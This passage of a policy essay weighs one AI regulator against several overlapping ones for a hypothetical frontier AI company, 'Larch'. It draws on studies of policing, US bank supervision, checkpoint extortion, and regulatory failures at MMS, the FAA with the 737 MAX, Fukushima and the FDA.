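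*Policing Metropolitan America* (1977) warned against reading too much into the maps. At 10 p.m., police forces with 5 to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, while forces with more than 150 officers had one for more than 4,200. But nobody had yet shown that the extra patrols protected people better.

### From police forces to regulators

The police studies show, contrary to what the reformers they were aimed at believed, that having a patchwork of agencies does not necessarily mean bad service. They provide much less evidence about whether a second AI regulator would help, because most of the forces had their own territory or their own hours. That arrangement is closer to *divided oversight* than to an *any-one-can-stop rule*.

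The studies also barely examine capture. The people a police force serves generally want it to do its job well, whereas an AI company may gain a great deal from being regulated badly.

Later evidence from policing is mixed as well. About four decades after the original study in the St Louis area, the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, found that policing there was extremely fragmented and that this had led to confusion. About a third of the municipalities in St Louis County with their own police force covered less than one square mile. This does not quite contradict the 1972 results, which measured how residents saw their own police, not how well the region's forces worked together. But forces covering such small areas are hard to reconcile with Vincent Ostrom's condition about scale.

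Community policing, which the Ostroms' results seemed to support, has also disappointed. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) accepts that it has generally been ineffective and attributes this to strategic interaction between federal, state and local forces. This defends the theory by saying that the system did not work as a polycentric system should. That may be true, but supporters need to state the conditions for success in advance, or they can explain away any failure this way.

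### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Carlisle and Gruby (2019) built a model that separates the attributes that make a system polycentric from the enabling conditions that help it deliver the advantages its supporters expect. The model is for shared natural resources, the subject of most of the research. Frontier AI differs from a fishery or a city in several ways that bear on Vincent Ostrom's conditions.

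The condition about scale is hard to meet because a model can do harm far from where its makers and regulators work. A resident of a small town who disliked its police could complain to the town council, but someone abroad who loses their savings because Larch 4 deceived them has no vote in Larch's home country and no influence over its safety institute. This is a reason for a national or international body to make decisions about release. For harms that depend on local use, such as bad advice in a hospital, a health regulator that knows the hospital is a better fit.

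Frontier AI also has few producers. The police researchers could compare more than a thousand agencies, and a bad agency affected mainly its own town. The same few AI companies would face every regulator, so they would be better placed to become the dominant group that Vincent Ostrom's theory rules out.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. Surveys could measure police performance because people know whether the police came when they called, but the public cannot know whether the safety institute tested Larch 4 properly. Even regulators may not know what they are missing. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that large private firms have some of the strongest expertise and control inside information, such as where their data comes from and how their models are designed. Independent bodies can correct one another only if the company has to show each of them what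 it knows.

Supporters of polycentric systems also value them for allowing regulators to learn by trial and error. One country can try a new form for reporting AI incidents, and others can copy it if it works. This is an advantage where mistakes are small and local, but it is a poor way to find out how little testing is safe, because a dangerous model that one lenient regulator lets through could do damage everywhere, perhaps irreversibly.

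Learning also takes time. An explainer by SESYNC, an American research centre on society and the environment, lists adequate time and resources among the features that help polycentric governance succeed. However, AI companies may release several new models before regulators have finished comparing what they learned from the last one.

Shared rules and ways to settle disputes are easier to provide, at least within one country. A legislature can pass one law that covers the safety institute, the cybersecurity agency and the consumer authority, and a court can settle disputes between them. Polycentric theory fits frontier AI best in regulating particular uses and in work such as incident reporting, and worst in deciding whether to release a very dangerous model at all.

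### Power inside the system

A map of agencies can show several independent centres without showing who holds power. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, argue that the main accounts of polycentric governance give little attention to power. They distinguish power over writing rules (design power), over how people carry them out (pragmatic power) and over how people define the problem (framing power).

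Larch could use all three without winning over any regulator in the usual sense. It might help write the technical standard that all three bodies apply. It might decide in practice how long their testers can use Larch 4, because it controls the computers. It might also persuade the public that the main danger is foreign competition, which would make a long test look irresponsible. Each body would remain formally independent, but their decisions would be biased in the same direction.

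In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), the same group reports that many polycentric systems are struggling to cope with the pace and scale of social and environmental change. They want researchers to include power in their models of these systems, but they do not conclude that a single authority would do better. A defender of polycentric governance could accept that proposal, since Vincent Ostrom's rule against a dominant group already allows for power, though he was thinking mainly of formal authority.

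Defenders can also reply that a single regulator is vulnerable to the same three kinds of power. In that case, as with bought influence, a second body helps only if it is independent in practice, which here includes having its own view of the problem.

### Who answers for a failure

Critics have long said that people cannot hold anyone responsible when many agencies share the work. In 1972 the Committee for Economic Development, an American business group, complained that the federal system of policing was "making evasion of responsibility easy" and left citizens confused about whom to blame. Elinor Ostrom replied that this was another claim without evidence, and she described a study near Nashville that had tested a similar claim.

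Berry Hill was a small town with its own police, inside a county where a large metropolitan force also operated. Researchers asked 106 residents which force was responsible for their neighbourhood, and 98 named the Berry Hill police alone. In neighbouring Woodbine, which formally belonged to the metropolitan force, 15 per cent of people said the Berry Hill police were at least partly responsible. To find out why, the researchers rode along with the Berry Hill police. They learned that officers routinely patrolled Woodbine and sometimes answered calls there, partly because the metropolitan force took all its patrols off the streets for roll call three times a day.

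The overlap had produced an informal backstop, and local people knew more about it than the official account recorded. They could see which police car came down the street, whereas victims of an AI system may not know which company built the model, let alone which regulator approved it. Berry Hill's officers also had no duty to cover Woodbine, so Woodbine's residents could hardly have complained if the officers had stopped doing so. A backstop between AI regulators that relies on goodwill would have the same weakness.

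Evidence from a town like this cannot show how accountability works across a whole regulatory system. Baldwin's review, whose subtitle includes the phrase "critical gaps", describes research that is often about water and marine governance. Few studies compare several regulators with a single one in the same industry.

### Whether to centralise international AI governance

Countries have no common government to write their rules or settle their disputes, so the conditions for polycentric success are hardest to meet between them. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues looked to the history of international institutions for guidance on AI. They found arguments for both designs:

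- Authority: the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987 although they are potent greenhouse gases. Resolving this conflict with climate policy took almost three decades. A central body can prevent such contradictions, but it can also overshadow other aims. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO).
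- Cost of taking part: every extra forum means more meetings and reports. Poorer countries and campaign groups feel this most.
- Speed: in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. A later round with 125 countries took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent.
- Membership: strict rules keep countries out. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, and its membership still proved temporary.

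The freedom to choose between forums, an international form of *regulatory arbitrage*, can help or harm. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and got a treaty elsewhere. But rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one body to another, ending at the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves. If AI follows this pattern, having many forums will give the most choice to countries and companies that are already powerful.

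Fragmented institutions sometimes merge on their own, as many separate trade agreements did in the WTO, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be best for a coherent set of AI problems, while a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they propose monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate and whether they fill gaps. The historical cases illustrate the arguments but are not a systematic comparison. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that the WTO's success may owe as much to American support as to its structure.

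Schiff updates the debate but does not settle it. The European Union has since moved towards central rules, while the United States has mostly preferred to regulate sector by sector. The European experience gives some support to the warning about slowness. EU officials had worked on AI for years, but the sudden popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely surprised them. They adapted the law before passing it, but Schiff expects major changes to be harder now.

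Schiff also treats centralization and strict enforcement as separate choices. Negotiators who agree on a single world agency for AI will still have to decide whether it can enter Larch's offices.

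## Statistical studies of industries with several authorities

In American banking, two supervisors take turns examining the same banks under the same rules, which allows a comparison that research on polycentric governance mostly lacks. Comparing different banks under different regulators is much less informative, because if one regulator's banks fail more often, the regulator may be lax or weak banks may have chosen it.

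### The same bank under two supervisors

A bank in the United States can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of it, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To reduce paperwork, the Riegle Act of 1994 led most of these state and federal supervisors to take turns examining each bank, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

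In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the supervisors. Because the supervisors take turns on a set schedule, a bank should be in similar condition, on average, whichever one examines it. The main sample covers about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. It includes only banks that did well in their previous examination, since weaker ones left the rotation.

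Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse, equivalent to rating roughly one bank in ten a full point worse. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. The table shows which supervisor was responsible when a rating changed.

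| Change in rating | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

The second supervisor did correct the first to some extent. While the federal supervisor was in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held slightly more capital, and their loan growth did not measurably slow. These effects were small. For example, the share of seriously overdue loans rose by about 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.16 per cent. Some banks also began adjusting their books in the six months before federal examiners were due, so the ratings may understate how much the supervisors differed.

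State supervisors then undid part of the correction by raising banks' ratings more often. Under a rotation, each new rating replaces the last one, so a bank rated badly by the strict supervisor can hope for a better rating next time. If the safety institute and the cybersecurity agency took turns reviewing Larch's models, Larch could save its riskiest release for the more lenient agency's turn, which an *any-one-can-stop rule* would prevent.

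### Whether the leniency did harm

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected to an earlier version of the study in a letter to the researchers. It pointed out that state and federal examiners talk regularly and often work together, so their ratings are not independent. But examiners who consult each other should give more similar ratings, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they left out the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

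CSBS's other main objection is stronger. It argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one, since examiners have to use judgment and a state supervisor may understand local conditions better. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, as CSBS represents the supervisors whom the study criticised and two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time. The gap in ratings does not show which ratings were correct, so the evidence on what happened to the banks matters more.

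The gap was about 40 per cent wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also wider where banks had repaid less of their government rescue money and where the FDIC had sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. But a local recession could both cause bank failures and make state supervisors more lenient, so the leniency may not have caused the failures.

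Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked at individual banks. When the gap between a bank's past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40 per cent more likely to later become a "problem bank", meaning one that supervisors rate 4 or 5. This held after they accounted for how good its earlier ratings had been. However, the outcome depends partly on the same examiners' judgment. Failures of individual banks were too rare for this test.

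A further test used the start of the rotation, when banks went from having both supervisors at every examination to having one at a time. Compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed, their ratings improved by 0.08 points and they reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a loss of strictness, assuming the tougher supervisor had prevailed when both were present. The banks' expenses also fell, so some may really have become healthier with less red tape.

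Even if the loss of strictness was real, it could have come from each bank losing its second examiner or from the federal examiner visiting half as often. A single federal supervisor examining every year might have done as well as the old pair. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their findings cannot show directly whether competing regulators are a good idea. The findings do show that a strict supervisor loses some of its effect when it shares the work with a lenient one, especially in bad times.

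### Why state supervisors were more lenient

To find out why the states were more lenient, Agarwal and colleagues examined where and when the gap was widest. The local economy mattered most. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices were weak. State supervisors apparently went easier on banks when strictness might have reduced local jobs and credit, which is also when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

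Examiners' skill also mattered, though less. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made a clear difference.

The gap was no wider in states where courts had convicted more officials of corruption or where integrity laws were weaker, so corruption did not explain it. States whose examiners often went on to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because the best examiners were also the most employable. This counts against the idea that officials are lenient in the hope of a job. However, the career data came from CVs on a networking website, and a statewide average could hide a few officials who did favours for particular banks.

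State supervisors were also more lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees. Large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding fits all the explanations. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) still said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states.

Leniency to protect local jobs would not count as capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the banks did not have to do anything to get it. A second supervisor can still help if it has less at stake locally. But federal supervisors are sometimes lenient too. According to CSBS, Citigroup's federal regulator still rated the bank's liquidity 3 out of 5 in November 2008, when the FDIC was considering a rescue and the regulator was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks.

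A country that hosts a frontier AI company may resemble a state with a large local bank. If Larch is a major employer and the government sees it as a national asset, the safety institute, the cybersecurity agency and the consumer authority may all be reluctant to stop Larch 4. For European banks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" that allow a more distant supervisor to intervene, particularly in hard times and with large banks. For Larch, that supervisor would have to be outside its home country.

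### Banks that change supervisor

Banks can also escape a supervisor by changing their charter, a form of *regulatory arbitrage*. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied moves between national charters, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees, and state charters. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with roughly two thirds of those that switched.

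This alone does not show that the new supervisors were lenient, because regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that manage to switch may be healthier. To separate this selection from the effect of switching on ratings, Rezende calculated the supervisory fees each bank would pay under each charter based on its size alone. Differences in these fees lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their soundness.

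Rezende found that switching in either direction raised a bank's chance of a good rating (1 or 2) to almost 100 per cent. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail. These results suggest that supervisors gave newcomers better ratings than they gave similar banks they already supervised. The method assumes that fee differences affect ratings only through switching, and it is most informative about banks for which fees matter, which tend to be small.

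Colonial Bank changed its supervisor three times before it failed in 2009. It joined the Federal Reserve in 1997, took a national charter in 2003, and returned to a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it.

Other research has found more benign reasons for switching. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, a third of which followed mergers. Managers said they wanted to offer new services such as insurance, save on compliance costs or expand across the country. Leaving out the mergers, Rosen found that banks' return on assets rose by about a tenth after a switch, without a significant increase in their risk of failure. In an earlier article, *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), he found evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and resisted changes that would add to their work.

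Small banks may simply want a supervisor who is easier to reach. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed, says that a state regulator is more likely than the OCC to answer a small bank's phone call. The University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* (2019) describes research in which many new banks chose the most stringent regulator to improve their reputation, regardless of how well they managed risk.

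Rosen's and Rezende's results conflict less than they seem to. Rosen included moves between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which left the state supervisor in place, while Rezende studied moves that replaced every supervisor responsible for the bank's rating. Rosen's data also end in 2003, after about 15 years of declining bank failures, so extra risks may not yet have caused any failures. Most banks that switch probably do so for ordinary reasons, and a minority to escape a supervisor who has found something wrong. A rule against switching during an investigation would stop that minority without doing much harm to the other banks.

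### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

In 2007 Countrywide, a very large American mortgage lender, changed from a national bank to a thrift, a type of savings bank that specialises in home loans. This made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) its supervisor. *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, in National Mortgage News, reported that the company said it would be better placed to grow with a single primary regulator. Its chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the change aligned its supervision with its "strategic objectives".

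Agarwal and colleagues summarise a different explanation from the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised a risky type of mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Countrywide was able to leave both federal supervisors. The case shows that a second regulator is of little use if the company can replace both, though it does not prove that Countrywide would have behaved better if it had stayed.

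The OTS also had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide, because it depended on fees from the firms it supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that both the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers they were afraid of losing. The center campaigns against abusive lending, but Rosen's figures show how much a regulator could lose when a bank left. The OCC lost 2 per cent of its budget when Chase Manhattan left in 1995, and New York's state regulator lost 27 per cent of its revenue when Chase's successor returned to the OCC in 2004.

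An AI regulator funded by fees from a handful of companies would be even more exposed. If four companies paid equal fees and one of them, Larch, could switch to another regulator, the first regulator would lose a quarter of its income if Larch left. It would not face this pressure if Larch had to pay a levy whichever body supervised it and the money did not go directly to that body.

The OTS had also supervised Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. The FDIC had backup authority over the bank, but CSBS says the FDIC board's own policy severely limited this authority, largely under the influence of the OCC and the OTS. In 2010 Congress abolished the OTS and made it harder for banks to switch regulators.

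### Lorries and checkpoints in Aceh

Companies that need approval from several bodies in turn face a different risk, which Olken and Barron (2009) studied on Indonesian roads in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*. Their surveyors accompanied lorry drivers on 304 trips in two provinces, including Aceh, and saw the drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. Direct observation is a major strength of the study, because people often conceal bribes when researchers ask about them.

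During the study, the government withdrew troops and police from Aceh after a peace agreement with separatist rebels, so the number of checkpoints fell for reasons unrelated to lorries. Officials at the remaining posts charged more, but not enough to offset the lost payments, so the total cost of a trip fell. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's model of independent offices that each charge for a permit. Olken and Barron also found signs of "hold-up", where an official exploits the fact that a driver has already spent money to get that far.

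The withdrawal makes it possible to separate the effect of the number of posts from other differences between roads, as long as peace did not also change how much drivers could pay or how much officials dared to ask. This evidence is relevant to approvals given in sequence. If Larch needed signatures from five offices in turn, the fifth could demand concessions unrelated to safety, because Larch would already have paid for the first four. Merging the offices would make approval easier for honest companies.

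The study is less relevant to safety inspection, because a lorry with a legal load should be allowed through and a dangerous model should not. The weigh stations are a closer comparison, because they enforce weight limits and may let an overloaded lorry through in return for a bribe.

The officials in Aceh charged less when there were more posts, which suggests a correction to the earlier worked example, where each regulator's bribe was fixed at 60 and a lax decision was worth 100. Two corrupt regulators who knew what the decision was worth might each settle for 45, and Larch would still make a profit of 10. A second regulator is a stronger deterrent when 60 is the least an official would accept, for example because of the risk of prison.

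### Layers of government in 80 countries

Comparisons between countries are broader but harder to interpret. In *Political decentralization and corruption*, Fan, Lin and Treisman (2009) combined data on government structure with a survey of firms in 80 countries about their experience of bribery. Firms reported more frequent bribery in countries with more tiers of government. They reported less where local or central government revenue was a larger share of national income. Fan, Lin and Treisman see a danger of uncoordinated demands for bribes as government becomes more complex.

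Fisman and Gatti had earlier found, in *Decentralization and Corruption*, that countries with more decentralized public finances had less corruption. Both findings could be right, because Fisman and Gatti measured how government money was divided, whereas the result about tiers concerns the number of levels of government. Fisman and Gatti also used indices of corruption, which can be misleading. According to *Localizing Development*, a World Bank book, people's perceptions of corruption are generally a poor match for how often it occurs.

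Asking firms about their own experience avoids some of this problem, but countries with many tiers of government also differ from others in size, history and wealth, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference. Counting tiers also doesn't show whether their powers overlap. Two national agencies that can each stop Larch 4 belong to the same tier, so a government could have both without adding the tiers that the study associates with bribery.

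## Case reports: when the main regulator was too close to industry

The hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture is usually showing that the industry deliberately brought about the shift in policy. Statistics can show that one supervisor is more lenient than another, but they rarely show what happened between its officials and the companies. Official inquiries can, because investigators read internal emails and interview the people involved. Three disasters are often cited as examples of regulatory capture: an oil spill, two air crashes and a nuclear accident.

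### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, oversaw offshore safety. Grossman (2011) recounts that the Reagan administration created it in 1982 to expand offshore drilling. The same agency sold drilling leases, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. It took in more than $9 billion in royalties in 2007, according to a Center for Public Integrity article that The Black Vault reposted. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

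The influence investigators documented was mostly small and personal. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors accepted lunches, hunting trips and places in shooting contests from oil and gas companies. Many of the inspectors had worked in the industry and known people there since childhood. One wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He told investigators he had never neglected his duties in return.

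Another finding was that an inspector visited a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. He had found 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of its platforms, but none in the four he made during the negotiations. He should not have made those four inspections, but their clean results are only weak evidence that he was lenient. If one inspection in three normally turns up a violation, four in a row will find none by chance about one time in five.

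The clearest exchange of gifts for a favor involved Don Howard, an MMS supervisor in New Orleans. He accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from a drilling contractor, then improperly issued a letter ordering the contractor to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at its request. The contractor seemed to need the letter to collect $90 million in insurance. MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the gifts.

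None of this is directly linked to the blowout. Gift-taking fell sharply after Howard's dismissal, three years before the disaster. Investigators checked 556 files for signs that companies had filled in their own inspection forms, but could not establish any fraud. They finished the Lake Charles report three weeks before the explosion, so it does not cover the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Rusch writes that the commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

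Weak rules are easier to connect with the accident than gifts are. For example, the agency did not require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the blowout, and had no standard for how to carry it out. But there are several explanations for the weak rules besides capture:

- Budget: the agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, as ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, notes in its summary of the commission's findings.
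- Skill: the commission also found that the agency lacked technical expertise.
- Political orders: successive governments wanted oil and revenue. An agency that favours drilling for this reason is doing what its political masters want, even if the companies benefit.

The best evidence that industry acted at the national level is that the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for drilling, also ran the committees that wrote offshore safety standards. According to the campaign group Oil Change International, the commission thought this double role compromised the institute. Overall, the evidence of capture is good for some local officials but incomplete for the agency as a whole.

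The government split MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict between revenue and safety but did not add a second safety regulator. JURIST's *National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill releases final report* (2011) reports that the commission also wanted fees on drilling leases to help pay for a safety agency. Such fees would address the shortage of money more directly than a split does.

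There is little evidence that the split helped. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses and was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster. Accident figures cannot show whether the split improved safety, because large blowouts are very rare and the safety rules changed during the same period.

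### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American airliners, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives. They worked for Boeing but represented the FAA, much as if Larch's own staff signed off tests of Larch 4 on the safety institute's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) allows the following sequence to be reconstructed:

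1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
2. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
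3. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
4. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks to Boeing, compared with 28 of 87 in 2013. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.
5. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that there would be another 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.
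6. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The case is stronger than the one against MMS. The public interest is easy to define, since the FAA is legally required to make sure that aircraft are safe. Boeing's minutes show that its staff deliberately tried to limit scrutiny, partly to save money. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an internal survey, 56 per cent of staff in the FAA's certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

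However, the disputes in which managers sided with Boeing were not about MCAS. The FAA made its worst mistakes over MCAS partly because it did not know what the system did, and a regulator that a company has misled is not necessarily captured. Boeing may have kept quiet because it expected an informed regulator to object.

Other reviews put more weight on ordinary failings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technologies. The reviewers did not consider extensive delegation unsafe if the regulator supervised it properly, though they had some interest in saying so because most aviation authorities delegate work in the same way. They also reported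 signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which suggests that the process was inadequate.

Political orders also played a part. A consultant quoted in Claims Journal (2020) points out that lawmakers had expanded delegation. This would be capture of Congress rather than the regulator if Boeing lobbied for it, but not capture if lawmakers simply wanted to save money.

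Having one regulator did not ensure that information reached the offices that needed it. FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign because they had helped test it, but they did not tell the office that assessed pilot training or the office that supervised Boeing. Merging Larch's three regulators could leave the same communication gap between departments.

### The authorities that grounded it first

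The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and authorities in China, Australia, Singapore, Britain and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the 737 MAX the next afternoon, after new satellite data and wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes.

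The foreign groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX are evidence that an independent second authority can help. Each country could close its own airspace to the plane without the FAA's permission, which worked within its borders like a rule that lets any one regulator halt an activity. The foreign authorities had no better data than the FAA, but they were more willing to act before the evidence was complete. Most of them also had less to lose, because Boeing was not a major employer in their countries. Europe's main aircraft manufacturer was Boeing's rival, Airbus, so a sceptic could suspect a commercial motive there. The later evidence about MCAS makes the decision look sound whatever the motive was.

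But the foreign authorities had accepted the FAA's approval, and they had not grounded the aircraft in the four months after the Lion Air crash. GAO describes an agreement between the United States and the European Union that lets each side streamline its checks of the other's certifications. Under it, each agency would rely on the other's tests "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). AIN (2021), an aviation news service, reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency had become progressively less involved in projects the FAA had approved. Several authorities had approved the aircraft, but their decisions depended largely on the FAA's checks, which in turn depended largely on Boeing.

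After the crashes, EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. About 20 of its experts worked on the review for around 20 months, according to its statement on the aircraft's return to service. No authority could do this for every product. Ky admitted to AIN (2019) that EASA, with a staff of 800, could not examine all the software analyses that manufacturers produce and concentrated on whatever was critical to safety. That approach might still have missed MCAS, because Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical. A second AI regulator with limited staff would have the same problem if it let Larch decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to need a second look.

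### Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

Japan also had a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, which was supposed to double-check the agency's work. It was a weak safeguard against capture because it had little power over the companies and depended heavily on others for information.

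An independent investigation of the Fukushima nuclear accident, set up by the Japanese parliament, found in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators had also told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to supply the justification. The investigators called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

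The evidence of deliberate industry action is stronger here than in either American case. The investigators found that the power companies had organised through their trade federation to delay or weaken new safety requirements, and that this had affected policy. Political orders and officials' lack of expertise also mattered. The government had wanted nuclear power for decades, and officials, who changed posts every few years, knew far less about the plants than the companies did. But the companies exploited both, so these explanations support the case for capture more than they compete with it. A separate government inquiry put more emphasis on a general failure to prepare for events that seemed unlikely.

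Japan responded in September 2012 by replacing both the agency and the commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority was attached to the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry, and the law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This shows that it can refuse a company, but does not prove lasting independence. In 2023 it had voted four to one to back a government plan to let reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenting member objected that the change was not based on new safety findings.

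### The Food and Drug Administration as a counter-case

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a well-known example of a single regulator that resisted a company. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The law at the time allowed a new drug onto the market unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The firm contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. After reading a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients, she asked for more evidence. In late 1961 doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the firm withdrew its application.

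Foreign aviation authorities checked the 737 MAX less because the FAA had approved it. Kelsey, by contrast, did not accept the drug's sales abroad as proof that it was safe, and she also had a source of information outside the company.

Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials resist pressure because they want to protect the agency's reputation with doctors, scientists, patients and politicians. A bad approval damages that reputation for years. On this account, these groups partly serve as a second regulator. They cannot stop a drug themselves, but officials who give in to pressure risk losing their trust. Carpenter also co-wrote the strict test for capture, which makes it harder to show that any agency, including the FDA, has been captured.

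Some critics think the FDA is too strict. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. A regulator that guards its reputation may well be too strict, because people who die waiting for a drug attract less attention than people killed by an approved one.

Others think the FDA has become too close to drug companies. Since 1992 the companies have paid fees that fund much of its review work, and in return the agency has agreed to review deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its outside advisers voted overwhelmingly that the evidence was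 inadequate. Congressional investigators later criticised its unusually close work with the manufacturer. The FDA's resistance to companies thus seems to depend on the period and the decision, and having a single agency neither guaranteed nor prevented it.

### Why the disasters mislead

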